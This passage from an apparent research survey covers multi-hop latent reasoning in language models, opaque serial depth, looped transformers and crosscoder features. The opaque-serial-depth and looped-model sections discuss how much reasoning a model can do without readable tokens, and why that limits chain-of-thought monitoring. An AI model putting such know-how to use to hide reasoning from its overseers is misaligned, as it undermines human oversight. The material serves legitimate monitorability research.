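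Patchscopes has a further weakness, which also affects the results of Biran and colleagues. The copied vector passes through more layers during the second prompt, and those layers can retrieve facts that the vector did not encode. A vector that encoded only the song "Imagine" might lead the model to write a description that mentions John Lennon.

Finally, unlike Biran and colleagues, Liu and colleagues did not filter out shortcuts. Checking that a model can recall every fact in the chain does not show that it used them. If a question asks for the official language of the country where an author was born, "English" is a good guess even if the model has identified neither the author nor the country. Longer chains may give more opportunities for such guesses.

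Liu and colleagues give good reason to doubt that the order in which entities become decodable shows the order in which a model computes them. Their findings cast less doubt on the claim that models chain facts when they have no shortcut. Even back-patching fits both accounts, because returning a late state to an early layer could either give the second hop more layers or strengthen the early recall of the answer.

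### A minimum number of steps

If a model reliably answers questions in which only the bridge entity connects the subject to the answer, at least two parts of its computation must happen in order, but this doesn't determine which layers perform them. In Wang and colleagues' network, the division between the steps fell at layer 5. In another network it could fall elsewhere, or the same lookup could happen at different depths for different questions.

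A question can also need more facts than ordered steps. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of model to compare two entities by attributes such as age. Comparing Anna's age with Ben's takes two facts, but neither depends on the other. The model learned to retrieve both at the same time in its lower layers and compare them in its upper layers. Here it did generalise to facts it had seen only individually, presumably because the lower layers already held every fact it needed.

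A model can also answer a chained question in one step. If it has often read about Dallas and its state capital, it might treat "capital of the state containing" as a single relation between cities and retrieve Austin directly. To show that a model answers a question in two steps, an experimenter therefore has to rule out one-step answers. Wang and colleagues did this by using random facts, and Biran and colleagues did it less completely with their filters.

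### Opaque serial depth

A correct answer to a chained question sets a lower limit on the number of sequential steps a model took, and the model's architecture sets an upper limit. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), of Google DeepMind, propose a measure of the upper limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They want to know how much a model can work out before it has to write something down, because people can monitor written reasoning much more easily than activations.

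They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply, apply the activation function | 2 |
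| Second hidden layer | multiply, add four numbers in two rounds, apply the activation function | 4 |
| Output | multiply, add four numbers in two rounds | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

Because the circuit can add numbers in pairs, widening the network increases its depth slowly, while adding layers increases it in proportion.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path of computation that doesn't pass through something a person can read. For an ordinary language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count each written token as readable, so the path starts again at every token and cannot be longer than one pass through the layers. Finding the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the model is infeasible, so they calculated upper bounds of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B.

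The definition also has to handle a version of the shortcut problem. A table listing the right output for every possible input would be very shallow, just as a model that had memorised "Dallas, Austin" would need only one lookup. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such tables by limiting how fast the circuit's size can grow with the model's parameter count.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, made the definition more precise. Their main change concerns what counts as readable. A token qualifies if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, and if nobody has since repurposed it as a code for something else. They also fix the size limit at $10^{26}$ operations. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of size $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, their measure is roughly

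$$L\left(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\right)$$

A model with 32 layers and vectors of size 4,096, processing a text of 8,192 tokens, would have a depth of 32 × (48 + 13 + 17) = 2,496. Doubling the length of the text adds only 32, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. In the open models that Sheffield and colleagues examined, depth closely followed the number of layers and had grown slowly over recent years. None of the open models that reason in writing exceeded 17,000.

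Depth in this sense is a capacity, and a model may use little of it. Sheffield and colleagues say their figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro is misleadingly high because the design contains long sequences of operations that do very little computing. A single lookup also takes many operations, so a depth of thousands doesn't imply that a model can chain thousands of facts.

### How many hops current models manage

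Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on chains of real but unrelated facts, with no chain of thought ("no-CoT"). For example, models had to name the state flower of the Nth state to join the Union, where N is the age at which Pushkin died. Few texts would connect Pushkin with a state flower, so a shortcut is unlikely. Greenblatt also chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

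Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. The Gemini figures are slightly less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off the model's reasoning, so he counted any response that included written reasoning as wrong.

Some of Greenblatt's other results suggest that the number of layers was not the main limit. Gemini 3 Pro answered only 18% of three-hop questions correctly without filler tokens, which are meaningless text added after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler lets the model compute at more positions in parallel but adds no layers, so it can't lengthen the longest possible chain. Greenblatt also tested models with tables of all the necessary facts in the prompt. When he repeated the problem as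 well, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. It could therefore chain four steps when it only had to match entries in a table. The difficulty probably lies in retrieving stored facts at the right depth, as Wang and colleagues' explanation would predict.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since gone further. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The most useful prompts for counting steps all end in the same way. The model has to find the airport that serves a certain capital city, the inventor the airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. The versions differ in how they identify the city, and each row below adds a step to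 the one above:

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can handle at most about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol two or three. These rough estimates come from one person's prompts, and he warns that the hop counts on his charts may be off by one. Hops also vary in difficulty. Replacing the Danube with a description lowered Astra's score by 8 percentage points, while replacing Ulm with one lowered it by 42.

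Depth alone is unlikely to explain Astra's advantage. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and GPT-4 answered fewer than one in ten of Greenblatt's two-hop questions. The two sets of questions differ, though, and Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models immediately before it. Subramani suspects that Astra runs some of its layers more than once. A bridge entity that emerged late in one pass could then return to the early layers, where the next fact may be stored.

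## Models that run the same layers repeatedly

If a bridge entity emerges too late in the stack, one remedy is to send it back to the early layers. Looped transformers, also known as recurrent-depth transformers, do this by design. They apply a block of layers several times, with the same weights each time, before producing a token. If $f$ stands for everything the block does, the stream after pass $r$ is

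$$x^{(r)} = f\left(x^{(r-1)}\right)$$

Running a block of four layers six times gives a computation 24 layers deep, but the model stores the weights of only four.

Depth is more like time in a looped model than in an ordinary stack, because an experimenter can run the loop for longer and see whether the result changes. In an ordinary stack, each layer runs once per token, so each step of the computation tends to have its own part of the model that performs it. In a loop, the same layers can perform many different steps, just as the same enzymes act on every turn of the citric acid cycle.

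### A fact stored once and used twice

The two-hop question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" shows what sharing weights can do. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, use it to explain why ordinary transformers fail. Suppose that a model has learned both facts, but only in its lowest four layers:

| Step | Ordinary stack of eight layers | Four layers run twice |
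|---|---|---|
| First hop | Layers 1–4 look up the performer of "Imagine" and write "John Lennon" | Layers 1–4 do the same |
| Second hop | Layers 5–8 receive "John Lennon" but hold no fact about his spouse | Layers 1–4 run again, look up Lennon's spouse and write "Yoko Ono" |

Wang and colleagues concluded that an ordinary transformer would need a second copy of the fact in a later layer. Their invented world had 40,000 facts, so an ordinary model that could use any of them at either hop would have to store 80,000 entries. A looped model needs only 40,000 for a chain of any length.

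This works only if the block can use "John Lennon" in the form its first pass wrote, as well as in the form of an input word. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training an eight-layer model on the same kind of invented facts, with the top four layers sharing the weights of the bottom four. It compared the stream that represented a bridge entity at the start of the second pass with the stream for the same entity as an input word. The cosine between them was 0.81 in the looped model and almost exactly zero in an ordinary one.

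The looped model correctly answered 97% of questions whose second hop used a fact it had seen only on its own, and 84% of questions where both hops used such facts. The ordinary model stayed near chance on both. Looping worked less well in other tests. With a more modern, Llama-style design, the two figures were 83% and 54%, and on natural-language questions they ranged from 62% to 79%. Zhang and colleagues also found that an ordinary model improved a great deal on these questions if they trained its upper layers directly on the missing facts, in the form the lower layers would deliver them. This is good evidence that the upper layers lacked the facts rather than the ability to use them.

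Kohli and colleagues separated the effect of weight sharing from the effect of the amount of computation. A four-layer block run twice learned to combine facts it had never seen combined, while an ordinary eight-layer model, which does the same amount of computation, never did. With the logit lens, they could read the bridge entity before the answer in the looped model. They could also read the bridge entity in the ordinary model, but the second hop still failed.

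They also trained looped models on longer chains. One model, trained with eight passes on chains of up to 12 hops, failed on longer chains until they let it run more passes, and then it solved chains of 19 hops. This is some of the clearest evidence of serial dependency in any transformer, since extra passes add computing time but no new weights or facts. A single pass can cover more than one hop, however, as one model learned 16-hop chains with only seven passes. Extra passes also eventually stopped helping, as the right answer's lead over the next-highest-scoring answer shrank, a problem known as overthinking.

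These models learned only invented facts, and *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) casts doubt on how well the skill transfers to facts that a looped model learns later.

### Sharing layers for arithmetic

The arithmetic experiment by Csordás and colleagues included a looped design, the mixture-of-experts universal transformer (MoEUT). A universal transformer shares its weights across depth. A mixture of experts replaces a large MLP with many small ones, called experts, and uses only a few for each token, so successive passes through the same layer can still use different experts.

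On the test with longer multiplication and division problems, MoEUT was 63% accurate and the standard transformer 48% when both had trained only on the answers. When they had trained on all the text, MoEUT was 36% accurate and the standard transformer 41%. MoEUT therefore did better only when it didn't have to learn to predict the random numbers in the questions. When Csordás and colleagues erased tokens from the residual stream at different depths, MoEUT seemed to use more of its layers than the standard model, even when it had trained on the questions. But they looked at only four examples, and MoEUT uses a mixture of experts as well as repeated layers, so the result can't be attributed to weight sharing alone.

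### Repeating layers in a model that never trained to loop

Some models end up with an ordinary architecture but a history of repetition. Researchers train a shallow model, copy its middle layers to make it deeper, and continue training, so that the copies start out identical and then drift apart. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, compared such depth-grown models with looped and ordinary ones on 22 tasks. They used two sizes, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters in the full versions. These are some of the scores for the larger size:

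| Design | Different layers | Layers run | Reasoning primitives | Maths word problems | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 16.6 | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| Four layers run six times | 4 | 24 | 33.8 | 3.4 | 15.1 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 35.4 | 5.4 | 17.3 |
| Four separate layers, four run four times, four separate | 12 | 24 | 39.9 | 6.9 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 34.6 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
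| Depth-grown (best version) | 24 | 24 | 48.0 | 18.2 | 19.1 |

Reasoning primitives are small tasks such as continuing a repeated list of words or working out `c` from "a=3, c=a". Looping doubled the four-layer model's score on these tasks. It helped much less on word problems, where every looped model scored far below the full ordinary model.

Kapl and colleagues then repeated a block of four middle layers at test time, with no further training. In the depth-grown models, this raised accuracy on a word-copying task by up to a factor of two. One repetition gave most of the gain, two usually gave the best score, and further repetitions often lowered it. The ordinary model, with the same architecture, rarely gained anything. So repeating a transformer's middle layers doesn't automatically improve its output, and how the model was trained seems to matter. The ordinary model did benefit when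 the team looped one block during the last part of training. Its score on GSM8K rose from 10.6% to 12.6%, while the best depth-grown model's rose from 13.3% to 17.4%.

Kapl and colleagues found that swapping a single layer in the middle hurt the model that runs the same four layers six times considerably more than it hurt the ordinary or depth-grown models. Looped models might be expected to tolerate such swaps well, since their layers repeat. The looped design with separate layers at each end was as robust as the ordinary and depth-grown models.

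These results make more sense if passes and layers are considered separately. Every pass of a loop is the same function, so swapping two passes can't change anything, even when the second needs the first one's result, as in the Lennon example. The layers inside the block are different, and their order can matter a great deal. In the fully looped model, the same four layers also serve as the first and last layers of the stack, where removing or swapping layers does the most damage in ordinary models. That would explain why separate end layers restored the tolerance, though those models also have three times as many different layers to compensate for the damage.

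Looping is therefore compatible with both refinement from pass to pass and ordered steps within each pass. The gain from repeating a block doesn't show which one the extra pass performed. On a chain of assignments, the extra pass might have followed another link or made an existing answer more definite.

### Looped language models

Several groups have released looped language models, all of them small. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, compared eight, including these:

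| Model | Layers in the loop | Layers that run once | Passes in training | Does the prompt re-enter at each pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (3.5B) | 4 | 2 before, 2 after | 32 on average | yes |
| Ouro (2.6B) | 48 | none | 4 | no |
| Parcae (1.3B) | 8 | 8 before, 8 after | 8 on average | yes |
| Rec-OLMo | 6 | 4 before, 4 after | 16 on average | yes |
| LoopUS (1.7B) | 25 | 2 before, 1 after | up to 20 | no |

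The last two are conversions of ordinary models. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Huginn, calls the model a proof of concept and reports that extra passes greatly improved its reasoning. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that the Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, matched models with up to 12 billion. Based on controlled experiments, the paper attributes this to using knowledge better rather than storing more of it, which fits the modest recall scores of Kapl and colleagues' looped models.

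### Looking for steps inside the loop

If a loop works through a problem in order, an intermediate result should become readable before the final one. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found an example of this in Ouro. Their lens measures how small changes in an early state affect a later one, averages this over many prompts, and uses the result to translate the early state into vocabulary. On a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, only words such as "footwear" appeared in the first pass. "Italy", which was not in the prompt, appeared in the second pass and remained in later ones. On an easier question, about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" appeared by the end of the first pass.

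Huginn's processing of arithmetic looked less orderly. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tested it on problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the 6 should appear before the 7. On 67 problems that Huginn got right, both numbers rose in rank during the early passes, and the final answer ranked higher than the intermediate one. The readings also depended heavily on the decoding method. The logit lens produced numbers after the first three layers of the loop but nonsense after the fourth, while sending the state through Huginn's own closing layers gave nearly the reverse. On GSM8K without written steps, increasing the passes from 4 to 32 raised accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.9%, compared with 24.9% when Huginn wrote out its reasoning.

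Most tokens don't seem to need the later passes. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, the top choice for 76–89% of answer tokens was already final after one pass. This is weaker evidence against ordered steps than it seems, because one pass of the larger Ouro already runs 48 layers, and many tokens are easy to predict. Huginn, whose loop has only four layers, reached its final choice for 33% of tokens after one pass and for 90% only after 8 to 11. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, note that scores can keep changing after the answer has settled. But the top choice switched about as often on harder maths problems as on easier ones, which resembles Csordás and colleagues' result for ordinary models.

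Extra passes can also reduce accuracy. The smaller Ouro model was trained with four passes, and when Olszowiec and colleagues ran it for six, its accuracy at predicting the prompt's next token fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. They conclude that it learned a pipeline of four steps rather than a process that keeps improving.

### Does a later pass need the earlier one?

When Wang and Reid tested this by changing a concept during one of Ouro's passes, the change had little lasting effect because later passes tended to reconstruct the original. They had to maintain the change through every remaining pass. The prompt doesn't re-enter Ouro's loop, so each pass must still get its information from the state it receives, but each pass does not simply carry the earlier pass's concept forward.

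Huginn depends even less on its earlier passes. Replacing the prompt information that re-enters the loop with that of a different prompt at pass 12 of 16, while leaving the state unchanged, switched the final answer to the new prompt's answer every time. The old answer faded within about two passes. Huginn therefore seems to keep recomputing its answer from the prompt instead of storing it, which looks much more like refinement than a chain of products.

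Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar pattern in how states settle. In Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama, each layer of the loop approached its own fixed state, so further passes repeated the same cycle. Once a loop has settled, further passes can't be carrying out new steps. Ouro's states kept drifting.

Within a pass, though, the layers of the loop went through much the same sequence of processing as a whole ordinary transformer, except in Huginn, and repeated it on the next pass. Attention patterns changed with position in the block in a similar way, and in Ouro the early layers of each later pass turned the state back from a next-token prediction into something more like an input. Olszowiec and colleagues also found that attention heads in the last layer of the loop kept their roles from pass to pass.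 A given layer therefore tends to do the same kind of operation every time, but at several different points in the computation, so identifying a step in these models requires naming both the layer and the pass.

### Changing what a layer can read

Hyper-connections and full attention residuals, two designs that strengthened the dependencies between layers in DepthBench, alter the residual connection instead of the weights. With full attention residuals, layer $\ell$ receives a weighted sum of earlier outputs in place of the plain one:

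$$\sum_{i<\ell}\alpha_{\ell i}\,u_i$$

where $u_0$ is the embedding, $u_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{\ell i}$ can differ for each receiving layer. Layer 30 can read layer 3 strongly and nearly ignore layer 29, while layer 31 does the reverse. There is then no single accumulating stream for a lens to read halfway up. Hyper-connections depart from the usual picture less, because information still accumulates in their several streams.

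Neither design changes the order in which layers run, but both make it easier for a layer to use a particular earlier result. The weights in attention residuals also directly show which earlier layers each layer could draw on, though a large weight doesn't prove that the layer used what it received.

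## Features spread over many layers, and crosscoders

Deleting, swapping or repeating a layer tests everything the layer does at once. But a layer contributes to many features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Neurons in several layers may also compute a single feature together. If this is common, a search for the layer that performs a given step could fail even when the model performs the step.

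### Overlapping features

Networks seem to represent most features as directions in activation space. According to the superposition hypothesis, they represent more features than they have neurons or dimensions by letting these directions overlap. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120° apart. When only one of them is present, with a value of 1, the readings along the other two directions are −0.5. A ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, removes these false readings. This method fails when many features are present at once, so it suits rare features.

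An MLP can compute features with similar efficiency, with each feature depending on a combination of neurons and each neuron contributing to several features. In cross-layer superposition, the neurons that compute a feature are in different layers.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, argue that it is quite natural for features to be spread over many layers in a transformer. When the upper of two neighbouring layers reads nothing that the lower one wrote, the two work like a single layer with twice as many neurons. Lindsey and colleagues call the layers "almost parallel branches", because the upper layer can still read the lower one's output if training favours this.

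Layers are especially likely to share a computation when a model has more layers than the circuit has steps. Suppose a model can detect a phrase in one step, using information available after layer 5, and layer 20 uses the result. Any of the 14 MLPs in between can do part of the detection, and nothing in the architecture favors keeping all the neurons for it in one layer.

### A network whose ANDs belong to no layer

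One can build a network by hand in which this happens. The network has many inputs, each on or off, and must compute for every pair whether both are on (the logical AND). With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs. One neuron per pair would be enough, but if only a few inputs are ever on at once, a large network can manage with about as many neurons as inputs. Each neuron reads a random set of inputs and outputs the number that are on, minus one, or 0 if none are. To find out whether A and B are both on, one averages the outputs of the neurons that read both.

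These neurons could be scattered at random over the MLPs of a deep network. If one part of the residual stream is reserved for the inputs and another for the results, no MLP's output changes what another MLP reads, so the final answer is the same as if all the neurons were in one large layer.

A miniature version has four neurons that read both A and B, one in each of four layers. Each also reads one other input, which is C in layer 1, D in layer 2, E in layer 3 and F in layer 4. The table shows the running estimate of "A and B" if each neuron contributes a quarter of its output:

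| Inputs that are on | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| A and C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After layer 1, the estimate is the same whether B or C is on, so a researcher examining only that layer could not tell which pair was present. With more neurons per pair, the false reading for A and C would be smaller, and a threshold could remove it.

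This network would behave like a real transformer in several of the experiments on layers. Swapping its layers does not change its final answer, and deleting one lowers the estimate only from 1 to 0.75. The estimate also rises steadily with depth, which looks like iterative refinement, although no layer corrects another layer's output. So the robustness and gradual improvement that researchers see in language models are compatible with a computation that has only one step.

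Longer computations still need an order, because an AND that takes other ANDs as inputs has to come after them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a construction by Hänni and colleagues that performs chains of such operations by alternating a layer of ANDs with a layer that corrects the accumulated errors. A network could therefore have real stages, each spread over several consecutive layers.

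### How a crosscoder works

Interpretability researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite one layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. If they train a separate SAE for every layer, each SAE captures only part of any feature that several layers compute together, and the SAEs learn the same feature again at every layer where it persists.

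Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the duplication with a hypothetical circuit. Features 1 and 2 are present in the stream from layer $L$ to layer $L+4$, and the MLPs of layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3, which also persists. An ideal description would have three features, but separate SAEs would list 13 (five copies each of features 1 and 2, and three of feature 3), with many arrows between them that only show that a feature persists.

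Lindsey and colleagues' solution is the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for all the layers together. If $a^\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, the crosscoder computes one set of feature values $f$ for the token from all the layers:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{\ell} W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, a^{\ell} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

It then reconstructs each layer's activation from the same $f$, using a separate decoder for that layer:

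$$\hat{a}^{\ell} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}\, f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most feature values at 0:

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert a^{\ell} - \hat{a}^{\ell}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i \sum_{\ell}\lVert d_i^{\ell}\rVert$$

Here $d_i^\ell$ is feature $i$'s decoder vector at layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a feature has a value of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1 at each of four layers. Its penalty is $4\lambda$, the same as for four separate features in four SAEs, which makes the crosscoder's loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. If the penalty instead used the length of all four vectors joined together, it would be only $2\lambda$, so merging the four features into one would halve it.

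A crosscoder counts something as one feature if it is active on the same inputs at every layer. Earlier work by Yun and colleagues also required it to have the same direction at every layer. The looser definition allows for feature drift, in which a feature's direction changes with depth. But it also lets the crosscoder merge features that merely occur together, even if the layers did not compute them jointly.

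There are three main variants:

| Variant | What each feature reads | What each feature reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | Every layer | Every layer |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | One layer | Only activations that the network computes after the one it reads |

An acausal crosscoder can use layer 30 to decide whether a feature is present at layer 3. This works for describing activations, but it can't represent how the network produced them, since later layers can't influence earlier ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends acausal crosscoders for studying relationships between features after the fact. The weakly causal type prevents later layers from helping to describe earlier ones, and a straightforward implementation needs computation that grows with the square of the number of layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy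 and colleagues, 2025) released weakly causal crosscoders for five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, each covering only four layers. Cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of MLPs, are strictly causal. Lindsey and colleagues note that strictly causal crosscoders can't capture what attention does, because they read a single token position while attention brings in information from others.

### What the crosscoder found in an 18-layer model

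Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, presumably because it could use one feature where the SAEs needed several copies. It also described the activity of the whole model with far fewer active features. But when training used a lot of computation, the crosscoder needed about twice as much as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

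They also tried intermediate designs. A weakly causal crosscoder needed three to four times as many features as the acausal one to perform as well. When they restricted each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, the results changed fairly smoothly as the window grew from one layer to all 18. If most features had been confined to narrow bands of, say, four layers, performance should have levelled off once the window reached that width, but it didn't.

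The decoder vectors show a similar pattern. The length of a feature's decoder vector at a layer shows how strongly the feature is present there. Most features peaked at one layer and weakened on either side, some suddenly but many gradually. Many remained substantial at most or all layers.

Feature directions also changed substantially across layers, even where the feature was strong, though they were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that the residual connections do not simply relay features unchanged. They also trained a crosscoder on the stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups: those present only before, those present in both, and those the MLP had newly computed. One new feature responded to words about uniqueness, such as "special" and "particular", and its strongest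 inputs were features for the individual words. Features in the shared group often pointed in different directions before and after, so MLPs seem to pass many features along while rotating them.

Cross-layer superposition would make features form gradually, but Lindsey and colleagues caution that gradual formation has other explanations. One layer might produce a feature on its own and the next might amplify it, which would also make the decoder lengths rise over two layers. The difference matters because amplification, unlike cross-layer superposition, is a serial dependency.

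### How far features persist

Other studies also provide evidence that features persist across layers. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) linked SAE features in adjacent layers by how strongly they correlated, and found that duplication was fairly common. Other features became more specialised in later layers or had no counterpart in the next one. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that found most residual stream features stayed relatively unchanged across layers.

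Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measured how much of a later layer's activation they could predict from an earlier one with a single linear map and a constant. They could predict a large share in Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, although in Gemma the share fell as the layers got further apart. A linear map can rotate a feature, so this method counts a feature as carried forward even if its direction changes between layers. It may overestimate persistence, because it also predicts new features that correlate with old ones.

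Poduval and colleagues then trained SAEs only on the part that the map could not predict. These SAEs reconstructed less of the activations' total variance. The researchers also replaced the activations of four Pythia layers with SAE reconstructions, each computed from the original activations. The model predicted text better with these SAEs than with ordinary ones. Much of what an ordinary SAE learns at a given layer is therefore probably old information, and the new part matters more to the model than its size suggests.

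Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, reported a result that seems to conflict with persistence. They trained a single SAE on the streams from every layer, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. Each feature therefore has the same direction at every layer but can be active at some layers and not at others. They rejected a crosscoder-like design because a crosscoder gives each feature one value for all layers, so it can't show where the feature switches on.

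For a single token, a feature was usually active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. The researchers had expected features to switch on at some layer and then stay on. If a feature is active only at layer 4 for one word and only at layer 10 for another, the variance of its layer is 0 for each word alone and 9 for the two together. Over 10 million tokens, the variance within a single token was only about 1–10% of a feature's total variance. A typical feature's variance was 54–88% of the variance over all features, so most features were not tied to a particular depth.

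Drift could explain part of this. If a feature's direction rotates between layers 4 and 5, a dictionary with fixed directions will represent it with a different entry at each layer. Lawson and colleagues tested this by first translating every layer with a tuned lens, which should bring the directions closer together. Features then stayed active over somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall results were similar. The sparsity rule may also contribute. The main SAEs allowed only 32 active features per layer, so a feature that stayed the same size could become inactive when others grew.

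The result is therefore better evidence against features having fixed locations. If the same feature appears at layer 4 for one token and at layer 10 for another, a method that searches only layer 4 will often miss it. The result doesn't show that features vanish after one layer.

### How many layers does a crosscoder feature depend on?

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, questioned whether crosscoder features really span many layers. They trained crosscoders on eight neighbouring layers from the middle of four small models. To measure how many layers a feature depends on, they blanked out one layer's activation in the crosscoder's input and recorded how much the feature's value changed. If $z_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$ on input $x$, and $M_\ell(x)$ is the same input with layer $\ell$ set to zero, the average relative change is

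$$S_i^{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(M_\ell(x))}{z_i(x)+\epsilon}\right|\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The feature's functional coherence is

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^{\ell}}{\max_\ell S_i^{\ell}}$$

With eight layers, the score runs from 1 (only one layer matters) to 8 (all matter equally). If blanking one layer changes the value by 80%, blanking another changes it by 40%, and blanking any of the other six has no effect, the score is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5.

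The same ratio calculated from the lengths of the decoder vectors was above 7 on average in Pythia 410M, which suggests that features are spread over almost every layer, but the functional coherence was only about 2. So a feature can have decoder vectors of similar length at all eight layers even though the crosscoder detects it from one or two.

Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure of the standard design and propose two changes. They build the encoder and decoder weights for all layers from smaller shared arrays, so a feature's weights at different layers are no longer independent. They also blank out each layer's input with 5% probability during training and require the crosscoder to reconstruct the missing layer anyway. A feature that depends on a single layer then does badly whenever that layer is missing. Neither change alone raised functional coherence, but together they roughly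 doubled it.

The new design also reduced reconstruction error by 25–50%. To test whether its features were useful, Demou and colleagues picked the single best feature for identifying each class in six text-classification tasks. These are the average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, out of 100:

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared weights | Shared weights and masking |
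|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder did worse than separate SAEs on three of the four models, which weakens the reconstruction-loss argument for crosscoders. Masking, the change that makes features depend on more layers, lowered the scores every time. The improvement comes from the shared weights, so it doesn't show that features are more useful when they span more layers.

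Better evidence for that claim comes from individual features. In Gemma 2 2B, features with high functional coherence included one for US states and cities (6.9) and one for verbs of advocacy such as "lobbying" (7.1). Those with the lowest score, 1.0, responded to digits, closing brackets and other surface patterns. GPT-4o-mini judged that 3,319 features captured a meaningful concept with the new design, compared with 405 with the standard crosscoder. However, the number of features for surface patterns also rose in three of the four models, and this evaluation can't separate the effect of masking from that of shared weights. Each result comes from a single training run.

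Functional coherence measures the crosscoder, not the language model, which ran normally throughout. A crosscoder can detect a feature that persists unchanged through eight layers by reading only one of them, so a low score is expected for such a feature and doesn't show that one layer computed it. A high score doesn't prove joint computation either, because masking trains the crosscoder to read the same information from several layers. The experiment does show that researchers should not infer from evenly spread decoder vectors that a feature depends on many layers.

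### Telling persistence from joint computation

There is strong evidence that features persist across layers, because several methods with different weaknesses agree. The evidence that layers of trained language models compute features jointly is much weaker. The network of ANDs shows that joint computation is possible, and gradual formation is consistent with it, but the crosscoder results don't rule out amplification. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They found no published limit on how many features a group of layers can hold in superposition, although such limits exist for a single layer.

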